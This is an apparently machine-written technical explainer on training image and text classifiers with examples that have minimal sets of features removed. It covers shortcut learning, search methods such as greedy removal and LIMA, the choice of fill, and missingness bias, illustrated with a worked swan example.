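# Counterfactual Data Augmentation by Minimal Feature Removal

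## What does it mean to train on examples with features removed?

Counterfactual data augmentation by minimal feature removal is a technique for training classifiers, which are machine-learning models that sort inputs such as photographs or reviews into fixed categories. The user looks for a small part of a training input, such as a few regions of an image or a few words of a text, whose removal changes the model's prediction. They remove that part, fill the gap, give the altered example a suitable label and add it to the training data. The aim is to make the model depend less on whatever the removed part contained. Such dependence is common. For example, a classifier can score highly in tests while relying more on the water around a bird than on the bird itself.

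### Classifiers, features and shortcuts

A feature is any part or property of an input that a model can use, such as a region of an image, a word, or the colour of a background. A classifier uses these features to compute one number per category, called a logit, and predicts the category with the highest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. Training adjusts the model to lower a loss, which is large when the correct label gets a low probability. For most classifiers, the loss is the cross-entropy, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of the correct label.

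Any feature that helps to predict the label in the training data will lower this loss. Some are core features, which make the label true, like the bird in a picture labelled "bird". Others are spurious features, which accompany the label without making it true. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, call a factor spurious if intervening to change it would not affect whether the label applies. The lake in a picture of a swan is spurious, because the swan would still be a swan without it. They point out that ordinary statistical learning does not make this distinction, because both kinds of feature carry information about the label.

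A shortcut is a model's reliance on a spurious feature. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained to tell stars from moons on images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout but guessed at random when position no longer predicted shape, because it had learned to use position. A rule that counted white pixels would also have worked on the images with the original layout, since the moons were smaller.

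Evaluation therefore requires two measures. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and it cannot distinguish the shape rule from the position rule. Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on test data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as sketches instead of photographs.

Even in a very simple model, relying on a spurious feature can raise accuracy on the training distribution and lower it when the distribution shifts. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, describe a linear classifier with a label *y* of +1 or −1, and with core and spurious features that each follow a normal distribution centred on a multiple of *y*. Suppose there is one feature of each kind, both centred on *y* with variance 1. Least-squares training then gives both a weight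 of 1/3, and the sign of the weighted sum matches the label about 92% of the time. A model that used only the core feature would be right about 84% of the time. If the spurious feature is reversed at test time, so that it centres on −*y*, the model that uses both features drops to 50%, while the core-only model stays at 84%. A method that removes the spurious feature may therefore lower in-distribution accuracy even when it works as intended, because the feature carried real information about the training distribution.

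*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a taxonomy of the field, notes that a spurious correlation can be perfect, with no exceptions in the training data. If every swan in the collection sits on water, reweighting the existing pictures can't separate the bird from the water, so someone has to find or make pictures that show one without the other.

### One picture through the procedure

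A classifier might give a photograph of a swan on a lake logits of 5 for swan, 3 for goose and 1 for pelican (invented numbers, ignoring other categories). The softmax then gives "swan" a probability of 87%, and the loss is 0.14, so ordinary training has little left to correct.

The procedure begins by dividing the picture into patches and searching for a set whose removal changes the prediction. Suppose that blanking two patches of water and the patch with the neck lowers the swan logit to 2 and raises the goose logit to 3.5. The model now predicts "goose", so those three patches are a removal set. The set is minimal if putting any one patch back restores "swan". It is smallest if no set with fewer patches changes the prediction. If blanking the head alone also produced "goose", the three-patch set would still be minimal but would not be the smallest.

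Removing a feature from an image means replacing its pixels, because every pixel must have some value. The replacement, or fill, can be flat grey, a blur, a patch of another image or generated background. The choice of fill matters because a model can learn to react to grey rectangles as readily as to lakes.

The altered example keeps the label "swan" because a person would still give it that label from the visible body and wings. If the removal set had covered the entire bird, the label would have been false.

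Finally the model trains on both pictures. In the form that Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, use for Subset-Selected Counterfactual Augmentation (SS-CA), a method for image classifiers, the total loss is

L = L(original, label) + λ · L(altered, label),

where λ sets the weight of the altered examples. With the logits above, and a fill that has the same effect as blanking, the altered picture gets a probability of only 17% for "swan" and a loss of 1.77, about twelve times that of the original. Training can lower it only by raising the swan logit relative to the others on the strength of what remains, which here means mostly the body and wings. As the model changes, so may the regions it depends on, and the search can start again.

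### Three meanings of "counterfactual"

Researchers use the word "counterfactual" for three different kinds of change to an input.

An output-flipping change makes a particular model give a different answer, and a counterfactual explanation is a smallest such change. *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (Martens and Provost, 2014) defines this precisely for text. If a classifier C assigns document D to class *c*, an explanation is a set E of words in D such that removing all of E changes the class, so C(D \ E) ≠ *c*, but removing any smaller part of E does not. (This is slightly stricter than requiring that putting back any single word restores the class, because when words interact, putting back two may fail to restore it even though either alone would.) In one of the paper's examples, a classifier stopped labeling a web page as adult content when six words were removed, including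 "welcome" and "enter". "Welcome" is on the list because adult sites have opening pages that greet visitors and ask them to confirm their age.

That definition is entirely about the model, so E may change if the model is retrained. It also doesn't tell us whether a human reader would still call the page adult.

A label-flipping change alters an example so that its correct label changes, and making one doesn't require a model. Kaushik and colleagues asked crowd workers to rewrite negative film reviews as positive ones and vice versa, keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. In *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, Chang, Adam and Goldenberg cut out the object that people had marked in an image, filled the hole to match the background, and labeled the result "not *y*", where *y* was the original label.

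A label-preserving change alters something that should not affect the label. Kaushik and colleagues describe 2018 work in which Lu and others swapped gendered words, such as changing "he" to "she" in a sentence about a doctor who ran because he was late, and trained on both versions. Chang and colleagues do the equivalent with image backgrounds, but they call those images "factual" and reserve "counterfactual" for images with the object removed.

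SS-CA further complicates the use of "counterfactual". It searches for image regions whose removal flips the model's output, but it trains on "label-preserving counterfactual samples", which keep their original label. Chen and colleagues and Chang and colleagues both remove regions from images and call the results counterfactual, yet one group trains towards the original label and the other away from it.

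Removing features is useful for correcting a model when it changes the model's output but not the correct label, because the model is then wrong. For example, the picture of the swan without its three patches still shows a swan, so the model should still output "swan". If the whole bird is removed, the model is right to drop that label. The search uses only the model's outputs, so it cannot distinguish these cases. A person, or a rule that stands in for one, has to judge whether the correct label has changed.

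### Two aims

One reason to remove features is to stop a model from using a spurious one. Chang and colleagues, for example, want to keep the background from influencing the prediction.

The other is to make a model use several core features where it now uses one. Chen and colleagues also use a swan as their example. The head, the neck and the wings should each be enough to identify the bird, but a trained model may depend on one of them and fail when that part is out of sight. This can happen even when the model uses no spurious features, since the neck, for example, is a valid reason to say "swan".

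For a single picture, both aims can require hiding the decisive regions and keeping the label. The removal set in the worked example contained both water and neck, so training on it would serve both aims. The criteria for success differ, though. A model that no longer relies on the lake should recognise swans on grass, and a model that uses several core features should recognise a swan whose neck is behind a reed.

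Progress on the first aim can also hinder the second. Joshi and He give an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. The premise describes a lady next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from it, but if an editor changes "eating" to "drinking", the hypothesis contradicts the premise. Every other word is the same in both versions, so a simple word-counting model trained on this pair would give weight only to the verbs. It would ignore spurious words, as intended, but it would also ignore "two" and miss the contradiction when an editor changes "two" to "three".

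### Where the idea came from

Researchers trained classifiers on texts with the decisive parts removed before such texts were called counterfactual. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, had an annotator highlight the phrases that made a film review positive or negative, then deleted one phrase at a time to produce "contrast" documents. Training required the classifier to be less sure of each contrast document than of the original by a set margin, and the contrast documents had no labels of their own. With the largest training set, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. Because a person chose the phrases, they may not be the ones the classifier used.

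Martens and Provost started from the classifier. The first version of their work was the working paper *Explaining Documents' Classifications* (March 2011). They meant the word sets mainly for managers, customers and developers who needed to know why a system had made a decision. They also saw that an explanation could expose a flaw in the model and so help improve it, but they described the repair as a job for the development team.

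Kaushik and colleagues added the changed examples to the training data, which made classifiers less sensitive to cues such as a film's genre. People took roughly five minutes to edit each review. Chang and colleagues automated the editing for images but still needed people to mark where the object was. Chen and colleagues name two earlier methods that selected regions based on the model's own behaviour, using heat maps computed from its gradients, but they argue that such maps only weakly reflect what a model uses. SS-CA instead searches for regions whose removal moves the prediction towards a rival class. It therefore combines Martens and Provost's kind of explanation with Kaushik and colleagues' practice of training on changed examples.

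### The recurring test sets

Most of the image experiments start from ImageNet, whose standard version has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Four test sets come up repeatedly:

- ImageNet-R shows objects from 200 ImageNet categories in other styles, such as paintings and cartoons.
- ImageNet-Sketch, which some papers shorten to ImageNet-S, has about 50,000 sketches across all 1,000 categories, with the shape of each object kept and its texture gone.
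- ImageNet-9 groups ImageNet categories into nine broad classes and puts each test object on a new background, taken from an image of the same class, of a random other class or of the next class in the list.
- Waterbirds pastes photographs of birds onto land or water scenes, so that in training 95% of waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of landbirds have land.

Only ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds test directly for a background shortcut. On Waterbirds, the most useful measure is often worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handles worst, usually one that was rare in training. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch change how the object itself looks, so a gain on them is welcome but does not show that a model has stopped using backgrounds.

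Even the direct tests need careful interpretation. Chang and colleagues trained a standard image network, a variant of ResNet-50, without augmentation and measured 82.0% accuracy on the original ImageNet-9 test images. Accuracy was 71.0% with backgrounds from the same class, 51.5% with backgrounds from a random other class and 47.5% with backgrounds from the next class. The 11-point drop with same-class backgrounds cannot come from a background that suggests the wrong class, and cutting and pasting the images probably accounts for part of it. The drop of about 20 points between same-class and random backgrounds is a better measure of the shortcut.

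## How is a minimal set of features found?

Let U be the set of all features in an input x, for example the regions of an image, and let x∖S be the altered input that results from taking out a subset S and filling the gap. Finding the smallest removal set means solving this problem:

minimise |S| over all S ⊆ U, subject to C(x∖S) ≠ C(x)

Here |S| is the number of features in S, and C gives the model's predicted class. Some methods require the model to predict a rival class chosen in advance.

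The direct approach is to try every subset, but n features have 2ⁿ subsets. A picture divided into 49 regions has about 560 trillion, and a computer that tested a thousand per second would need about 18,000 years to test them all. Starting with the smallest subsets helps when the minimal set is small, because only about 2.1 million subsets have five regions or fewer. Testing those would still take over half an hour per picture, far too long for a training set the size of ImageNet's.

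Most methods therefore accept a set that is minimal, or close to it. Checking that a set is minimal takes little computation, since it only requires putting each feature back on its own and seeing whether the original prediction returns. Proving that a set is the smallest is much harder because it means ruling out every smaller combination.

### Sets that break a prediction and sets that suffice for it

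A related problem is to find a minimal set of features that are enough on their own for the model to keep its prediction. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) call such a set a sufficient input subset. They choose a score, such as the probability of the predicted class, and a threshold. The set must keep the score at or above the threshold when they replace all other features with average values.

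The difference matters when a model has several cues for the same class. Suppose a picture of a swan has four regions: head, neck, wings and lake. The swan logit is 3 if the head, the neck or both are visible, plus 1 for the wings and 1 for the lake. The full picture scores 5, and the strongest rival class stays at 2.5 whichever regions are removed. The head alone is sufficient, since 3 is more than 2.5, and so is the neck alone. But removing only one of them leaves the logit at 5, so both must be removed to change the prediction, which lowers the logit to 2.

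S is a removal set exactly when the remaining features are not sufficient. If revealing more features never hurts the prediction, a removal set must include at least one feature from every sufficient set. If a model had ten cues that were each sufficient on their own, its smallest removal set would contain all ten.

Carter and colleagues search backwards from the full input, repeatedly masking the feature whose loss lowers the score least until everything is masked. They then restore features in reverse order until the score reaches the threshold, and the restored features form one sufficient set. They mask this set and look for another among the remaining features, stopping when those alone can't reach the threshold.

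On the swan, with a threshold of 2.5, this procedure finds the neck and the head as two separate sufficient sets, then stops because the wings and lake give a score of only 2. Together, the two sets are the smallest removal set. Masking all the sufficient sets found always brings the score below the threshold, but it can remove more than necessary. For example, if the model had needed the head and neck together, both would be in a single sufficient set and both would be masked, although removing either one would be enough to break the prediction.

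Sufficient sets can be very small and hard for people to recognize. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, used backward selection to keep 5% of the pixels in images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A network trained on full images classified 94.8% of these fragments correctly, compared with about 95% of the full images. Four people classified a sample of the fragments with an average accuracy of 19.2%, where guessing would give 10%. For an ImageNet network, an average of 9% of the image was enough for 90% confidence, and the pixels were mostly outside the object. In a picture of a pizza, they were on the edge of the plate and the table.

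Carter and colleagues also trained new networks on the fragments alone. These networks reached 95.0% accuracy on fragments of test images, compared with 51% for networks trained and tested on random selections of 5% of the pixels. The researchers conclude that the fragments contain real statistical patterns in the data. A possible weakness is that the first network's prediction guided the choice of pixels, so their arrangement may itself reveal that prediction.

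Removing one such fragment would not necessarily change the prediction, since the other 95% of the pixels may contain more sufficient sets. The fragments were also specific to one network. A second network with the same design, trained from a different random start, classified only 25.8% of the first network's fragments correctly. Removal sets may be just as specific to the network used to find them.

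### Greedy removal and redundant cues

Greedy removal takes out one region at a time, choosing the one whose removal lowers the score most, until the prediction changes. With n regions it needs at most n(n+1)/2 evaluations, or 1,225 for 49 regions. It works well when each region contributes independently, but the table shows that it does not work well on the swan (when regions tie, it removes the lake before the wings and the head before the neck).

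| Step | Drop from removing head | Neck | Wings | Lake | Region removed | Swan logit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | lake | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | wings | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | – | – | head | 3 |
| 4 | – | 3 | – | – | neck | 0 |

The prediction changes only at the fourth step, when the whole picture has been removed, although removing the head and neck would have been enough. The search does not try that pair early because neither region has any effect by itself.

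A second pass corrects this result by starting with all four regions removed and restoring them one at a time. Each region stays in the picture if the prediction remains changed. Restoring the lake gives a logit of 1, and restoring the wings as well gives 2, so both can stay. Restoring either the head or the neck changes the prediction back to "swan", so these two regions stay out and form the smallest removal set.

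A single pass may not find the smallest set. Suppose that removing the head alone would change a prediction, and so would removing the neck and two patches of water. A pass that starts with all four regions removed and tries the head first will restore it, because removing the other three still changes the prediction. The pass then ends with a minimal set of three regions, although removing the head alone would have been enough. If restoring a region can sometimes make the correct class less likely, a single pass may not even reach a minimal set, and it has to be repeated until no more regions can be restored.

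The swan also shows why a well-known guarantee for greedy search does not apply. A score is submodular if it has diminishing returns, meaning that adding an element to a set raises the score at least as much as adding it to any larger set containing that set. If the score also never falls as the set grows, greedy search for k elements reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best score possible with k elements.

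Here the score is the drop in the swan logit, and the elements are the regions removed. Removing the head from the full picture doesn't change the logit, but removing it after the neck lowers the logit by 3. The returns increase, so the score is not submodular. Any pair of redundant cues has the same effect. Greedy search can then fall far short of the best choice. If a visible head or neck added 30 to the logit instead of 3, greedy search would still remove the lake and wings first, for a total drop of 2, while removing the head and neck would lower the logit by 30.

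### LIMA and its guarantee

LIMA is a greedy method for ranking image regions by importance without using gradients. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, usually divide a picture into 49 groups of similar neighbouring pixels. They build up a set S one region at a time, choosing the region that gives the highest value of

F(S) = 20 · consistency + 5 · collaboration + 0.05 · confidence + 0.01 · effectiveness

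Consistency measures how far S suffices for the prediction. It is the similarity between a vector that stands for the class and the model's internal representation of the picture with only S visible. Collaboration measures how far the prediction depends on S, and is 1 minus the same similarity when S is removed. Confidence is high when the model's output probabilities are concentrated on few classes, and effectiveness is high when the regions in S differ from one another.

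To save time, LIMA fills the ranking from both ends. In each round, it evaluates all remaining regions and puts the best one in the first open place. It then retests the eight that scored lowest and puts the weakest in the last open place. For 49 regions, this takes 805 evaluations instead of 1,225.

The output is a full ranking of regions, so a user who wants a removal set has to remove regions from the top of the ranking until the prediction changes. SS-CA, from Chen and colleagues, adapts the search to find such a set by adding a rival class to the objective.

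LIMA grew out of an earlier method, for which Chen, Zhang and colleagues claimed the 63% guarantee in *Less is More* (2024). Their proof that the objective is submodular assumes that each region is small and contributes to the prediction. It then uses linear approximations in which, for three of the four scores, a region's gain is about the same regardless of what else is in the set. These approximations leave out the kind of interaction between head and neck that causes the problem. In 2018, Carter and colleagues had already called submodularity an inappropriate assumption for learned models.

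In the current version of the LIMA paper, Chen and colleagues no longer make the claim. They state that the objective is not submodular and present the greedy search as a practical method to be judged by experiment.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, several of whom also worked on LIMA, go further and argue that this type of objective cannot be submodular except in a trivial case. They study the equally weighted form

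F(X) = G(X) + G(U) − G(U∖X),

where G is the model's response when only the given regions are visible. The reason lies in the symmetry of the formula. Adding F(X) and F(U∖X) always gives 2G(U), which is a constant. If F had diminishing returns, then F(U∖X), viewed as a function of X, would have them too, because swapping every set for its complement preserves the property. But F(U∖X) is a constant minus F(X), and the minus sign turns diminishing returns into increasing ones. Both can hold only if each region adds a fixed amount regardless of the others, in which case F is called modular.

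The swan is such a case. With its logit as G, the head and neck always add 3 each to F, and the wings and lake add 2 each. Greedy search on this combined score selects the head and neck first and changes the prediction in two steps. Combining sufficiency with removal can therefore solve a problem that removal alone does not. Gu and colleagues likewise suggest that the removal term compensates for interactions between regions.

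However, this advantage depends on the weights and the number of interchangeable cues. With LIMA's weights of 20 and 5, again using the swan logit, the head adds 60. The neck then adds only 15, while the wings and lake still add 25 each, so greedy search picks the neck last and removes all four regions. Equal weights also fail with a third interchangeable cue, such as a beak counted separately from the head. The three cues then add 3, 0 and 3 in turn, and greedy search removes all five regions, although removing the three cues would be enough. A put-back pass would correct both results.

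None of this shows that greedy search ranks regions badly in practice, as Gu and colleagues also point out. Their method, PhaseWin, scans all remaining regions once per phase, sets weak candidates aside and compares only the most promising ones closely. The number of evaluations therefore grows in proportion to the number of regions, rather than to its square as in greedy search. PhaseWin is designed to reproduce the greedy ranking, so it presumably reproduces most of that ranking's mistakes too.

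### Optimised masks, heat maps and human choices

Another way to avoid testing regions one by one is to optimise a mask. Each region gets a number *m* between 0 (fully visible) and 1 (fully replaced by the fill), and gradient descent adjusts all the numbers together to minimise

score of the original class + λ · (sum of all *m*),

where a larger λ favours removing less. Thresholding the result gives a set of regions. Carter and colleagues describe a 2017 method by Fong and Vedaldi as looking for a small set of features whose omission would change the decision. They warn that this goal can produce artefacts that change the output but are hard to interpret. Redundant cues are a difficulty here as well. Fading the head slightly has no effect while the neck is fully visible, so the first gradient steps may point only to the wings and lake.

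A small removal set is different from a small change spread over the whole input. In *FIMAP*, Chapman-Rounds, Bhatt and colleagues train a neural network to produce the smallest perturbation that changes a classifier's decision. For continuous features, they measure the perturbation's size by the sum of squared changes, so it can alter every feature slightly without removing any.

Heat maps are faster still. A class activation map scores each position in an image by how strongly the features that a convolutional network detects there favour a class. Grad-CAM, a widely used version, uses gradients to weight these features. Removing every position that scores above a chosen threshold takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. But the procedure does not test the effect of the removal, so the prediction may not change, or the removed region may be much larger than necessary.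 Chen and colleagues add that the quality of such maps depends heavily on which layer the user chooses.

People can also choose the features, as when they highlighted phrases for Zaidan and colleagues or marked objects for Chang and colleagues. Human boxes follow the meaning of the picture, which helps when the aim is to remove a whole object, but they don't show what a particular model uses. A person asked to mark the evidence for "pizza" would mark the pizza, while the network in the overinterpretation study confidently predicted "pizza" from the plate and table alone. Carter and colleagues make the same point about automatic explanations, warning that a method that favours regions that look sensible to people can hide a model's reliance on other regions.

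### How faithful are the resulting attributions?

The usual tests of faithfulness remove or reveal regions in order of their attribution and track the model's output. The deletion score is the average output as the most important regions disappear, so lower is better. The insertion score is the average output as these regions appear on a blank image, so higher is better. A third measure, µFidelity, is the correlation between the importance of a set of features and the drop in output from removing them.

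The most recent detailed figures come from the LIMA paper, in which Chen and colleagues tested several methods on 5,000 ImageNet pictures that a ResNet-101 network had classified correctly. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the picture, RISE averages the model's output over many random masks, and HSIC-Attribution measures the statistical dependence between such masks and the output.

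| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | µFidelity (higher is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.052 | 0.148 | 0.182 | 0.6 |
| RISE | 0.110 | 0.492 | 0.383 | 0.8 |
| HSIC-Attribution | 0.087 | 0.445 | 0.581 | 0.9 |
| LIMA | 0.057 | 0.654 | 0.420 | 5.0 |

LIMA clearly leads on insertion. Integrated Gradients is slightly better on deletion, the test closest to finding a removal set, but it scores very poorly on insertion. HSIC-Attribution has the highest µFidelity. Because no method is best on all three measures, calling one "faithful" is not very informative without naming the test.

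Grad-CAM does much worse than LIMA in the same paper's test on a face-recognition model, with a deletion score of 0.287 against 0.067 and an insertion score of 0.372 against 0.585. This supports the claim that heat maps like Grad-CAM's can be weakly faithful, but the test is narrow because it uses only aligned photographs of faces.

LIMA's results warrant caution because its developers ran the comparisons themselves and because its objective directly rewards what the insertion and deletion tests measure, which is the model's response to the selected regions alone and to the picture without them. Some of its lead therefore comes from this overlap between objective and tests. LIMA's scores also depend on how the picture is divided. On CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, its deletion score was 0.093 with groups of similar pixels and 0.191 with segments from an automatic object-outlining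 tool. The second score is worse than those of RISE and Integrated Gradients on the same model.

Speed also limits what is practical for training. At five seconds per image, running LIMA's ranking once on every ImageNet training image would take about 74 days on a single graphics card like the one used in these tests.

An unfaithful ranking does less harm when building altered examples than when explaining a decision. However a set is chosen, one more evaluation shows whether removing it changes the prediction, and a put-back pass can then restore regions that did not need to be removed. A poor ranking mostly adds time or leads to a larger set. The check cannot show whether the prediction changed because of the missing content or because of the fill that replaced it.

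## What replaces the removed features?

Removing part of a picture always means overwriting it, since even zero is a value. Zero means black in raw pixels, but average grey in the many networks that first subtract the average colour of the training data. Convolutional networks slide the same small filters across the filled area as across the rest of the picture, so the fill alone can change a prediction.

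### Fills for images

The common fills differ in what they leave behind and in what they add.

| Fill | What can remain of the removed feature | What the fill can add |
|---|---|---|
| Black, grey or the average colour | its outline | hard edges, and a colour that may suggest a class |
| Blur | its colours and rough shape | softness that is rare in sharp photographs |
| Random noise | its outline | a texture that photographs lack |
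| The region's own pixels, shuffled | its colours and brightness | grain |
| Values taken from nearby pixels | little, if the edge blends in | a patch without structure |
| A patch of another image | its outline | a seam, and features of another class |
| A generated background | its shadow, or a new version of the feature itself | invented objects and traces of the generator |

No fill is neutral in every domain. In ultrasound, for example, a black region is itself a signal, so *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) fills the removed region with pixels drawn at random from elsewhere in the scan. This keeps the local range of brightness but destroys the structure.

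### How much damage the fill does

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary pictures got 76.68% of ordinary test pictures right, but only 0.5% of the altered ones. New networks trained on altered pictures from the start reached 63.53%, recovering about 63 of the 76 points lost. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information, and the first network failed mainly because it had never seen such pictures. The 63 points are only an approximate measure of the loss caused by this unfamiliarity, because a retrained network may use the remaining pixels in ways that the original did not.

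Hooker and colleagues test attributions with a procedure called RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). They remove the pixels that an attribution ranks highest, retrain the model, and measure how far accuracy falls. They also tested it on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and removed the 12 useless ones first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, even though no information had been lost, but with retraining it held until they began to remove the informative features. They conclude that the value that replaces a removed feature is uninformative only if the model has learned to treat it that way.

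Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call the distortion missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They blacked out small square patches in ImageNet pictures and found that a ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, that resemble pictures full of black squares. Predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first, and with a quarter of the picture gone, they were largely unrelated to its content. Filling the patches with average grey, random colours or noise gave similar results. Blur caused less bias, but people could still roughly tell the class of a completely blurred picture.

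This is a serious problem for the search for removal sets. When Jain and colleagues removed the patches that an attribution method ranked highest, the ResNet's predictions changed about as fast as when they removed random patches. Optimised masks like Fong and Vedaldi's did no better. A removal set found with black fill may therefore change the prediction mainly because the black squares look like a crossword.

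Vision transformers can avoid much of this. They cut a picture into patches, turn each patch into a token (a list of numbers that also records the patch's position) and can process any number of tokens. Jain and colleagues left out the tokens for the removed patches, and the transformer mostly kept its predictions even when large parts of the picture were missing. This avoids having to choose a fill colour, but the positions of the remaining tokens still show where the gap is, so the outline of the removed feature may remain.

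Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) developed layer masking for convolutional networks in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*. Each layer processes only the visible part of the image and pads the edge of that part with averages of neighbouring values. With layer masking, a ResNet-50 still had an accuracy above 70% when half the patches were removed at random.

Transformers are not immune if the user blacks out patches instead of dropping tokens. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly labels "tumor". Black patches over irrelevant areas change the prediction to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. They measure the bias across a dataset as

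Σ q(c) · ln(q(c)/p(c)),

where p(c) is the share of ordinary inputs that the model assigns to class c, and q(c) is the share of masked inputs. If a model calls 50% of ordinary scans healthy but 90% of masked ones, the bias is 0.37. Zero means that the shares have not changed, although individual errors may still cancel out.

Their correction, MCal, leaves the classifier unchanged and learns a linear adjustment to its logits so that predictions on masked inputs match those on the originals. It reduced the bias about as well as remedies that take more computation, such as retraining, and sometimes better. A search for removal sets could use the adjusted outputs, but an adjustment trained to preserve predictions may also hide some real changes in the prediction.

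### The outline as a clue

A fill can hide every pixel of an object and still show its shape. For example, a grey area shaped like sunglasses on a face suggests "sunglasses". To measure this effect, Balasubramanian and Feizi covered each object with a mask of its exact shape, then cut the mask into quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner. The rearranged mask covers the same area, but its outline no longer shows the object's shape, and parts of the object are visible. Accuracy should therefore be much higher with the rearranged mask, unless the model was already using the outline of the intact one.

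For sunglasses and obelisks, the difference was much smaller with black or grey fill than with layer masking, which suggests that the model was using the outline. The colour of the fill probably helped too, since sunglasses are often black and obelisks grey. Colour can also mislead the model, which often misclassified the prairie grouse as the black grouse when the fill was black.

Training on grey fill did not fully solve this. A ResNet-50 trained on pictures with grey patches generally handled grey areas well, but it still appeared to rely on the outline for classes such as sunglasses.

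Masks that follow a model's attributions can reveal the class even without tracing an object. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a network on nothing but black-and-white maps of which pixels an attribution method had selected in CIFAR-10 pictures. It predicted the class with almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full pictures. They describe the leak with mutual information, I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

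I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

Here C is the class, M the mask and x′ the filled picture. The first term on the right is the information the picture gives about the class once the mask is known. The second is the information the mask gives by itself, and the third is what the mask adds once the picture is known. If the fill is a fixed colour, anyone can read the mask off the picture, so the third term is zero and all the mask's information about the class leaks.

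Their alternative fill replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. Direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 and diagonal neighbours 1/12. A small network could detect fixed-colour pixels almost perfectly, but it detected these averaged pixels much less reliably. The fill also made rankings of attribution methods more consistent. The correlation between rankings from removing the most important pixels first and rankings from removing the least important first rose from about zero to 0.61. However, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that a bias linked to the blurriness of attribution maps remains with this fill.

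### Generated backgrounds

An inpainting model fills a hole with content that fits the surroundings. Most recent ones are diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing noise step by step. Their fills look natural, but they may restore what the user removed, since that also fits the surroundings. Balasubramanian and Feizi give the example of a dog's snout, which an inpainter may paint back. Minimal removal sets are especially prone to this because they often cover only part of an object. If a swan's body and head remain, an inpainter will probably fill in the neck, just as it will probably fill a gap in water with more water.

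Removing a whole object is easier, but *CrimEdit* (2025) reports that simple inpainters often put random objects in the hole. Newer removal models, trained on pairs of pictures with and without an object, can also erase visual effects that the object causes in the masked area. *Exposing and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2023) excludes pictures in which the removed region is too large, because large regions are hard to inpaint realistically.

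The detail that diffusion models invent to fill a gap can look natural and still differ from the original. *From Redaction to Restoration* (2026) compared diffusion on medical images with Telea's method, an older technique that uses no generative model. Telea's method scored 0.96 for structural similarity to the original and diffusion scored 0.83, where 1 means identical. The gaps were small, such as text boxes, so the result may not apply to whole objects.

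Repeating an experiment with a different inpainter can show whether a finding depends on how the first one fills the removed region. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), which studies how people and AI models describe scenes with an object removed, replaced its diffusion model with an older type of generator. The main gap between people and models remained.

### Removing words

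In text, a user can simply delete a word and close the gap, but the new text may mean something else, as when "not a good film" loses "not". Other options are to replace the word with a special mask token, set its internal vector to zero, block the model's attention to that position, or average the model's predictions over words that a language model suggests for the gap.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared all five. They trained the language models BERT and RoBERTa on natural language inference and sentiment classification, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens (words or parts of words) at random. Blocking attention and using the mask token preserved accuracy best. Zero vectors were up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token, and deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than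 blocking attention. Averaging over suggested words produces the most natural text, but it was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best option, perhaps because plausible words add evidence of their own.

Hase and colleagues disagree with Hooker and colleagues about why unfamiliar inputs are a problem. They argue that, for any one trained model, replacing the features clearly caused the change in prediction, but the change may not reflect anything the model learned from its data. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then explains a prediction by replacing the word with the mask token. That token never appeared in this training, so BERT's response to it depends largely on the starting weights and training settings. If a removal set is based on such a response, the altered example corrects an accident of training instead of a shortcut.

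The proposed remedy, Counterfactual Training, gives the model a second copy of each training text with the same label but only 5% to 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but accuracy on texts with tokens removed rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between the replacement methods almost disappeared.

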